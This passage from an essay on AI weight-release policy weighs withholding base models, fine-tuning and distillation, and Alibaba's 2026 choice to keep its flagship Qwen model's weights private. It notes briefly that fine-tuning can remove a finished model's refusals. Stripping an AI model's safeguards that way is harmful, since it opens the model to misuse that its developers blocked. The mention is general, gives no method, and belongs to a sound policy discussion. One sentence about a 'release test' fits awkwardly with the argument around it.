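Keeping the base model private does not prevent retraining, though. s1 and LIMO both started from a finished model, and fine-tuning can remove a finished model's refusals. Publishing the finished model also immediately gives everyone the results of the expensive part of post-training, including people who could not have done it themselves, and gives other developers a strong teacher for distillation. Without the base model, researchers cannot measure what the training added. Withholding it is therefore a weak way to limit what people can do with the weights, and its main value is making the release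 test more accurate.

The remaining choice is to keep the strongest model's weights private and publish weaker ones. Alibaba, whose Qwen base models were the starting point for much of the research described here, released its latest flagship without weights in 2026. This lets the company monitor use, withdraw access and correct mistakes, which no form of open release allows. But customers have to trust Alibaba with their data, and outside researchers can no longer examine or retrain its best model. Anyone with a copy of the older Qwen weights can still use them, and new training methods will continue to improve them.
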